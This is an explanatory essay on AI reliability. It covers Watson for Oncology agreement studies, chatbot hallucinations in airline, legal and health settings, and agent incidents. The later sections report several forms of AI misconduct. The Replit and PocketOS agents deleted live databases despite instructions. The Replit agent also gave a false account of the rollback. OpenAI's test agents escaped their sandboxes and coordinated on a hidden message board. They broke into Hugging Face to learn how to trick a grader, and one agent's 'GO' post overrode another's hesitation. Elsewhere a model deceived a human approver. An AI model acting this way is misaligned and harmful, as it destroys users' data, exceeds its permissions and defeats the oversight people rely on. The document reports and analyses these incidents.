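Researchers at several hospitals tested Watson for Oncology by counting how often its advice agreed with that of a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to decide on a patient's treatment, for the same patients. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients. It counted a match if the board's choice was among the treatments Watson listed as either "Recommended" or "For consideration", which is more generous than requiring it to be Watson's first choice.

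Watson's rates of agreement with specialists were often high. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a Shanghai hospital's study of 250 patients with bowel cancer, found that Watson agreed with the specialists in 91% of cases. But the rate was only 72% for stage II rectal cancer, which a hospital that looked only at the overall rate would have missed.

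Agreement rates also varied by country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects breast cancer results of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand. Disagreements in China arose mainly from what patients or hospitals could afford, and those in Thailand often from regional guidelines. A larger Thai review of 590 cases found about 80% agreement overall for both past and new patients. Among new patients, agreement ranged from 63% for ovarian cancer to 95% for colon cancer.

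Some of the studies were small. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covered only 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at one Korean hospital, too few to estimate the rate of agreement precisely. Others had a possible conflict of interest. Several contributors to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) worked for IBM Watson Health.

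The deeper problem is that the agreement rate doesn't measure whether Watson is right. Suppose Watson agrees with the board on 910 of 1,000 patients. If the board is right about the other 90, Watson has made 90 errors. But if Watson is right, those patients are the reason to buy it, because for the rest it only confirms what the doctors had already decided. The agreement rate is 91% either way. It also counts recommending a slightly more expensive drug the same as recommending one that could kill a bleeding patient, so it doesn't show how serious the errors are.

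A less famous system can also agree with doctors at a high rate. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a decision tool called MATE, which helps such meetings follow published guidance on breast cancer and agreed with the doctors in 93.2% of cases. MATE and Watson were tested on different patients, so this doesn't show that MATE was better, but it makes Watson's rates less impressive.

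Researchers would have to follow the patients to find out whether Watson or the doctors were right. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined how agreement between the two related to the prognosis of patients with stomach cancer in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*. But they used past cases, and patients with straightforward disease are both easier to agree about and more likely to survive. Separating the effect of Watson's advice from the effect of having a simpler disease would take a trial that randomly assigned patients to doctors with or without Watson.

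In 2017, IBM employed 7,000 people in its Watson health division and saw health care as a $200 billion market, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The sale is evidence that IBM's plans for health care had disappointed, but it is only indirect evidence that the cancer advice was poor, because it covered far more than the cancer product.

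### What carried over from the quiz

Watson's reputation from quizzes carried over easily to medicine. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Artificial Intelligence Comes to Cancer Care* introduced it as the system that had beaten human champions two years before and was now ready to advise on cancer. People often judge how well a system will do one task by how well it did another, and researchers have since run experiments on how they do this. Winning a quiz was weak evidence that Watson could advise on cancer, and IBM already had results that should have made it cautious.

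In 2008, Ferrucci's team tried an early version of Watson on questions from TREC, a research competition for question-answering programs. TREC's questions were also factual, and simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues. Watson's accuracy was above 50% on *Jeopardy!* but only about 35% on TREC. Its TREC accuracy rose above 60% after the team added some components built for TREC and retrained the model that ranked the answers. They could retrain it because TREC's questions came with known answers. Watson needed retraining even to move between two sets of factual questions, so its success at trivia was little evidence that it could advise on cancer.

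*Jeopardy!* has decades of clues with one accepted answer each, but cancer treatment has no such answer key, because good specialists in different countries may choose different treatments for the same patient. Without a large set of known answers, IBM had no good way to check Watson's confidence. Watson's 14% confidence in its answer "Toronto" was useful because the team had tested such estimates on thousands of clues. A small number of invented patients can't show whether the treatments marked "Recommended" are right 95% of the time or 70%.

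Feedback was also much slower in cancer care. The quiz team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years and could learn within days whether a change had helped. A cancer treatment may take months or years to show an effect, and even then nobody learns how the same patient would have done on another drug.

The quiz's rules had also provided much of Watson's safety by limiting its losses, and IBM couldn't take those rules into a hospital. Watson could stay silent on most clues and bet little on the last one. A program that advises doctors can decline to answer too, but the doctor still has to treat the patient, and nobody can set a limit in advance on the harm a wrong drug will do.

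### Who caught the errors?

Watson for Oncology only gave advice, so a dangerous recommendation could harm a patient only if a doctor followed it. An oncologist would probably notice if it recommended a drug that worsens bleeding for a patient who was already bleeding. Cancer treatment was still high-stakes, but the doctor's review kept the severity of Watson's known errors low.

The report of no harm is weaker evidence about less obvious errors. If a doctor accepted a treatment that was slightly worse than the alternative and the patient died a few months early, the death would look like the ordinary course of the disease, and nobody would have a reason to record it as a failure of Watson.

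This protection also depended on doctors who could have managed without the system. The tumour boards in the agreement studies already knew what they would do, and could reject advice that looked wrong. A small hospital without a cancer specialist has more to gain from such a tool but is less able to spot its mistakes. A patient who puts the same question to a chatbot at home may have no doctor checking the answer.

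## What have wrong answers from chatbots cost the people who relied on them?

Watson put five question marks after "Toronto" because it had estimated that its answer was probably wrong. Chatbots rarely give such a clear warning. They run on language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models can describe an invented court case as confidently as a real one. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The known losses from relying on chatbots range from part of an air fare to, several families allege, the death of a relative.

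### Why a false answer reads like a true one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer the best-known explanation of why language models produce falsehoods and why later training doesn't remove them. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate text. A large model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. Researchers asked a leading open model for the birthday of one of them, Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model had learned the format of birthdays, but nothing it had learned could determine which date was right.

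The researchers turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are drawn at random from E plausible falsehoods. The model "accepts" a statement if it would produce it with a probability above 1/E. Then:

rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − two correction terms

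The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model counts as accepting a falsehood only if it produces it with a probability above 1/E, at least twice as much. If the model rejects a true statement, most of the probability that statement should have had goes to falsehoods. The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities are about right overall, which pretraining encourages.

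A model can't recognise a birthday it has never seen, so it will get some wrong. To estimate how many, the researchers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A bigger model wouldn't help, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

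That result covers only the pretrained model. Developers then train it further, and they could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or an admission of ignorance. On an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, guessing is worthwhile only if the contestant is more than 50% sure, because a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one wins. These benchmarks have no such penalty, so developers who train a model to score well on them are training it to guess.

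OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the older model would score −51 out of 100 and the newer one −4. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that scoring caused the guessing, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates.

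Kalai and colleagues want benchmark instructions to include a penalty for mistakes. If a test requires a confidence of at least t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. At 90% confidence that is nine points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average by answering, and should not answer if it is less sure. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies with the user and the task.

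They put much of the blame on public benchmarks, which is convenient for a company that decides how to train its own models. People also often rate answers during later training, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on those ratings could reward bluffing even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

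Some researchers think hallucination can't be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering from a fixed list of known facts and saying "I don't know" to everything else. But a model that does this will be less useful, and users may prefer a competitor that always gives an answer.

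### Air Canada's bereavement fare

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

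In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Of this, C$650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest was interest and fees.

Moffatt could easily have checked the answer, because the chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada used this in its defence, but the tribunal rejected the argument because the airline couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had phoned an Air Canada representative that day to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule. The airline was in a much better position than Moffatt to catch the error, since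 it had written the policy and ran the chatbot.

The company ended up bearing the loss, but this took 15 months and depended on the customer having kept a screenshot. A customer who had no screenshot, or who gave up after the first refusal, would have paid for the mistake themselves.

The Air Canada case is better evidence of who pays for a chatbot's mistakes than of how language models make them. The chatbot may have been a much simpler program repeating a sentence that an employee had written, though people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and the conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

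### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to read a precedent before they cite it, so court filings are a good test of whether people check a chatbot's work when they have the skill and a strong reason to.

The first famous failure came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned these citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for not admitting the error.

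*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the database listed 2,184 cases worldwide by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026.

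The rise in cases may have stopped. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The third-quarter count may still rise, because decisions can take a while to be listed, but two consecutive falls are more encouraging than anything in the earlier counts.

The largest American penalty in the database involving a lawyer is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations in three briefs. A lawyer from outside Oregon was fined $15,500, and the remaining $94,704.38 was for costs and fees. The judge ordered a local lawyer to pay 15% of the costs and fees because that lawyer had failed to take a meaningful part in the case, Mealey's *Fake Citations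 Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports. The judge also dismissed the lawsuit. He called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal. The penalty was far above the median of $3,000 for lawyers' cases with a known dollar amount, though Vaquill found an amount in only 158 of them.

Fines are a poor measure of the loss, because a lawyer's client can lose the whole case. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer kept filing invented citations after the judge had warned him. The judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer was later ordered to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs.

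### Why the lawyers didn't check

Part of the answer is that most of the citations are real. "AI is just too good — but not perfect," Charlotin says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). In the main *Flycatcher* brief, 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. If the lawyer had looked up two at random, there was a 58% chance that both would have been real (46/60 × 45/59), and he might have concluded that the rest were fine. He ran the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

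The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who used the chatbot Claude to draft a court filing. After a clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000.

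Specialised legal software reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Many of these tools search a library of real documents before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those rates may be out of date, but recent court orders still involve lawyers who use these products.

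Opposing lawyers and judges are supposed to provide a second check, and they catch many of these errors but not all. In a California dispute over custody of a Labrador named Kyra, one lawyer cited two invented cases, the opposing firm repeated them, and a judge signed an order that relied on them. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) also quotes Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases and thinks many more go unnoticed. If he is right, Charlotin's database mostly records cases in which somebody eventually checked.

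### Health advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is usually the only person in a position to check the answer, and they are asking because they don't know. They are also the one harmed if the advice is bad. Courts don't record these harms, so there is no equivalent of Charlotin's list, and the best evidence comes from experiments.

In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use.

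On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. But people who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. Users left out important details when they described the scenario, and they sometimes missed the chatbot's correct suggestions.

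Even a model capable of giving the right answer can fail to help, which is a different problem from hallucination. A high score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence that a model will help a worried person who types in only half of their symptoms. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for the missing symptoms.

OpenAI's consumer health service, a newer product, had trouble even with complete descriptions. In *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on variations of 60 cases written by clinicians, producing 960 responses. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the emergency responses it recommended less urgent care than the doctors thought necessary. These were written cases, so nobody came to harm, and a real patient who got worse might have gone to hospital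 anyway. I still find the number worrying, because someone told to wait a day has a reason to ignore symptoms that should change their mind.

Chatbots have done better when a clinician stays in charge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that warned them of possible mistakes as they worked. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI took part in the study, and patients in the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they reported feeling afterwards. But the study is decent evidence that the same kind of model can help someone who is able to reject its advice.

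### Emotional reliance

Some people turn to chatbots for company or comfort, and then there may be no factual claim to check at all.

Adam Raine was 16 when he began using ChatGPT in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. According to *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), they allege that the chatbot became their son's main confidant within weeks, discouraged him from seeking help and later helped him plan his death. They also allege in court filings that it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response to the lawsuit and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families have since brought similar cases against the company.

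These are claims by the two sides in a lawsuit, and they can't settle whether the chatbot caused his death. People who are already in danger may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so some users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on them. To measure a chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who had nobody to talk to, or who talked to somebody else.

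Adam's parents weren't reading the conversations, but according to his father's testimony to the US Senate, OpenAI's own software had marked 377 of the boy's messages as containing signs of self-harm. Stokel-Walker writes that the company never contacted the family or the authorities. If that is right, the systems detected the risk and nobody acted on it. Acting on such flags is hard at scale. Stokel-Walker also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that around 500,000 users a week show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking. Any rule for contacting families would produce many false alarms, and might drive some people away from the one place where they were talking about their problems.

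The alternative to a chatbot is often a waiting list. In a poll by Mental Health UK, 37% of British adults had used a chatbot for mental health support. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults to either a therapy chatbot or a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell further in the chatbot group. However, staff monitored those conversations and stepped in when necessary, which is what the Raine family says was missing. The trial supports a supervised, purpose-built service, but I don't think it is strong evidence about a teenager using a general chatbot alone.

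### How often does a wrong answer do any harm?

These cases all became known because something went badly wrong, so they are weak evidence about the typical mistake. Chatbots make many mistakes. Stokel-Walker cites a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of chatbots' answers about the news contained significant errors, and the chatbots had altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. If errors like these usually harmed people, the total harm would be enormous and obvious. Most readers probably never act on the wrong date or the garbled quotation.

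*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report that most legal professionals now use general AI tools at work. The United States has more than a million lawyers, and the database contains 587 American cases involving them over more than three years. Even if Volokh is right that the true number is ten times higher, only a small fraction of these lawyers have filed invented material. Some of those who did still won because their arguments were sound without the fake cases.

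Whether a chatbot is worth the risk also depends on what the person would have used instead. A lawyer can search a database of real decisions. Volokh says that before chatbots, lawyers might misquote a case but almost never cited one that didn't exist. In this respect, an unchecked chatbot is clearly worse for a lawyer than the old method. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have had no good alternative, so a chatbot that is right most of the time could leave them better off on average.

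The strongest reason not to take much comfort from the low average harm is that people who use chatbots without expert help are poorly placed to notice wrong answers. A small hospital using Watson without a cancer specialist has the same problem. A law firm can have a junior lawyer spend an afternoon checking 60 citations, while a tenant fighting eviction may not know where to look.

Everyone in these court cases could at least read the document before filing it. Companies are now selling lawyers AI systems that are supposed to do a legal job from start to finish. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, told KIOS that he is wary of them because mistakes happen when the middle steps are hidden, even if the lawyer is careful.

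## What happens when the system acts instead of answering?

A lawyer who gets an invented case from a chatbot can still look it up before filing the brief. If the software can also file the brief, the invented case may reach the judge before the lawyer has read it.

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software that runs some of that text as commands and returns the results to the model, which then writes the next command. One request from a user can lead to hundreds of commands. Some products require the user's approval for the riskier ones, but many users turn the approval requests off or stop reading them, so an error can take effect before anyone sees it.

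How much damage an error can do depends on the agent's permissions. A command to delete a database does nothing in a chat window, but it can close a business if the agent has the server's password. Security engineers call the possible extent of this damage the "blast radius". Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne, quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that it can grow significantly once an agent has access to data, tools and outside systems. An owner can therefore limit the damage without knowing how good the agent's judgement is, for example by giving it read-only access to files so that it can't delete them.

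### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 100 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that the agent gets every step right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent therefore fails on 63% of these tasks, although it would complete about 90% of tasks that took ten steps. To complete 90% of the 100-step tasks, it could make an error on only about one step in 1,000.

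Real agents usually do better than this because they repair some of their errors. A coding agent that runs its program and gets an error message can change the code and try again. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to one in 1,000, and it completes about 90% of the tasks.

Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose the agent makes no errors on 90% of tasks, but misunderstands the other 10% and gets a tenth of the steps in them wrong. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it now completes 90% of the tasks instead of 37%. The error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how many tasks an agent will complete.

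The calculation also leaves out severity. It counts a task as failed after one unrepaired error and doesn't include what the agent does next, which may do the most damage. Abdelwahab, the Railway employee who wrote about the PocketOS deletion, says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written a paper on agents that fix failing computer services, describes the same pattern to TechTarget. Trying another fix when something goes wrong gets an agent through most long tasks, but it can also make the agent's worst failures worse. The PocketOS agent, for example, was trying to fix a login problem when it deleted the database.

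### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary English. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the agent was using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Lemkin posted about the experiment every day. He had complained that the agent made unrequested changes and invented data, but Tom's Hardware reports that he still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day. On the ninth, he discovered that the agent had deleted his live database, even though he had told it that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning it should change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports.

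When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when a query came back empty. It also said he could not restore the database with Replit's rollback function. He tried it anyway and got his data back. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

The agent's claim that it panicked is poor evidence of why it deleted anything. A language model that gets an angry question about a mistake will write a plausible apology, and people often explain such mistakes by saying they panicked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm the deletion itself.

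The false statement about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion. It was an ordinary hallucination, but Lemkin was relying on it to decide whether his data still existed. If he had given up, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback function, so he could have checked.

The Stack is sceptical, noting that Lemkin didn't publish all of his instructions to the agent and that "production" overstated the importance of a project he had built quickly to test the product. That seems fair, and it means the actual loss was small. But a hospital's database would have been no safer, because the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation and nothing in Replit's software stopped the agent from ignoring it.

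Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Replit began separating development databases from those that hold live data, so that a mistake in one would not reach the other, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Neither change depends on the agent obeying an instruction.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS had a separate testing environment, but its agent still deleted the live data. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he published before he knew how it would end.

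On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine job in the test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed an access token, a long password that lets one program send commands to another, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The volume turned out to hold both the live database and the backups PocketOS was relying on.

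Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted the chief executive of Railway, the cloud provider, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent Saturday helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

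More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The usual figure for the disruption seems to come from that point, including the one in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, but the disruption lasted longer. Crane announced the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware dates to 27 April, so the firms worked with a three-month gap in their records for two to three days.

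PocketOS eventually got everything back, according to Railway. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane was wrong to think the backups were gone, but he had no way of knowing this, and apparently nobody at Railway could tell him for at least a day.

### The agent's error or the permissions?

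Crane mostly blames the two companies whose products he was using. He had chosen Claude Opus 4.6, which he calls the best model on the market, so he doesn't see how a better model would have helped. The agent also had written rules against destructive commands, both from Cursor, which makes the coding tool, and from PocketOS itself. Such rules can make an action less likely, but they can't make it impossible. After the deletion, the agent produced a list of the rules it had broken. As with Replit, the list is weak evidence about what caused the error, but it shows that the rules were in the text the model had been given.

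He criticizes Railway more harshly, because its system carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. He also says that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab disagrees. He writes that Railway offered narrower tokens, but the page for creating them didn't make it obvious which one to choose, and the easiest path led to the most powerful one. Either way, a man who wanted to edit some web addresses ended up with a token that could destroy his company's data.

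Railway has a reasonable defence, since its interface had always worked this way and customers' automated scripts relied on it. The design was tolerable when only scripts used it, because a script runs only the commands somebody wrote into it. It became much riskier with agents, which can produce a command nobody had thought of and then search the computer for a password that makes it work.

PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup with another company.

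The agent's error caused the accident, but the permissions and backups explain most of its severity. If Anthropic had made the model half as likely to guess in such a situation, accidents like this would happen half as often but be just as severe. The 48-hour delay that Railway has since added makes nearly all of them recoverable, and it works equally well when an employee deletes the wrong volume by mistake.

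### Hugging Face, July 2026

PocketOS had left its token within the agent's reach, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry.

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find a flaw in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure the limits of what the models could do.

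OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a system that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet through the same system. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it didn't know about the notes or understand what they meant. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a working message board again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

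Some agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for answers elsewhere, and on 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but it didn't yet know whose. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the same day the agents also took control of part of its research network. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

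OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main finding, according to one of them (Greenblatt, 2026), was that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

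The investigators had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and took no payment. But OpenAI limited the study almost entirely to 7–13 July and excluded its own safeguards and the extent of the break-in. We therefore have only OpenAI's account of what happened before and after that week. Its description of missed warnings is fairly believable, since they embarrass the company.

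### Why so many agents joined in

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI had never seen a model solve. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Training had rewarded persistence, and the agents rarely gave up.

Most of the agents already had the hidden text, which they had worked out by cheating. But some had read in the published description of ExploitGym that a grader also checks how an agent got the answer. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents got the answer, so breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

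Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt likewise found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, which matters for Bostrom's argument about systems that behave well only while they are weak. But the agents worked hard to hide their cheating from the grader.

The message board let hundreds of agents build on one agent's error. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it reasoned that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned that "GO authorization" had arrived and resumed, although no person had authorised anything. Some agents refused to take part, but hundreds of others continued.

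The agents shared what they found, so only one of them had to discover a way in. Someone running 1,200 separate tests might instead expect a few dozen to go wrong in different ways. The arithmetic for a single agent over many steps doesn't account for this sharing.

### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI adds that its agents ran code on dozens of servers, obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents had used four accounts on other services.

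Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The company could undo most of the damage, but nobody can make copied data private again, and it is hard to be sure that an intruder with so much access left nothing behind.

The stakes were much higher than the harm done. Many companies download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own computers, so a tampered model could have spread the harm to all of them. That didn't happen, partly because Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion, and partly by luck, because the agents were looking for test answers.

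### Was it only a problem with tests?

OpenAI argues that its customers have much better protection. After the break-in, it measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also found that its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

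OpenAI calculated these figures itself, afterwards. It had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it knew about the incident, so they may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before. A hundredfold reduction is still large, but customers run far more agents than OpenAI's researchers do, and a hundred times as many uses would cancel it out.

Other developers had similar failures that summer, which makes it harder to blame one company's carelessness. TechTarget lists several:

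- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into the live systems of other organisations without permission.
- On 5 August, Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company's systems during a security test.
- On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.
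- Days later, researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had left its sandbox to look up the answers to a test.

The incidents differ greatly in severity. Kimi K3 used an internet connection that the testers had mistakenly left open to search a public website, much like a student checking the answers at the back of the book. The AISI case is more worrying because many plans for using agents safely depend on a person approving risky steps. An agent that misleads that person can get around the check without breaking into any system.

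One of Anthropic's three incidents went undetected for months. During that time, anyone who checked the model's record would have counted no failure, and a decision to give it more access because of that record would have been based on a wrong count.

We can't infer from these cases how often agents break into other companies' systems in ordinary work. Many of them happened in tests that asked a model to attack something, and a model told to attack is more likely to hit the wrong target than one that is sorting invoices. But the cases do show that models are able to break in, and a customer's agent could have the same ability. Crane describes an agent that went looking for an access token while doing a routine job.

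### What people did afterwards

OpenAI shut down the internal model that had led the attack and restricted access to its files. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company describes the cost and the research delay as significant.

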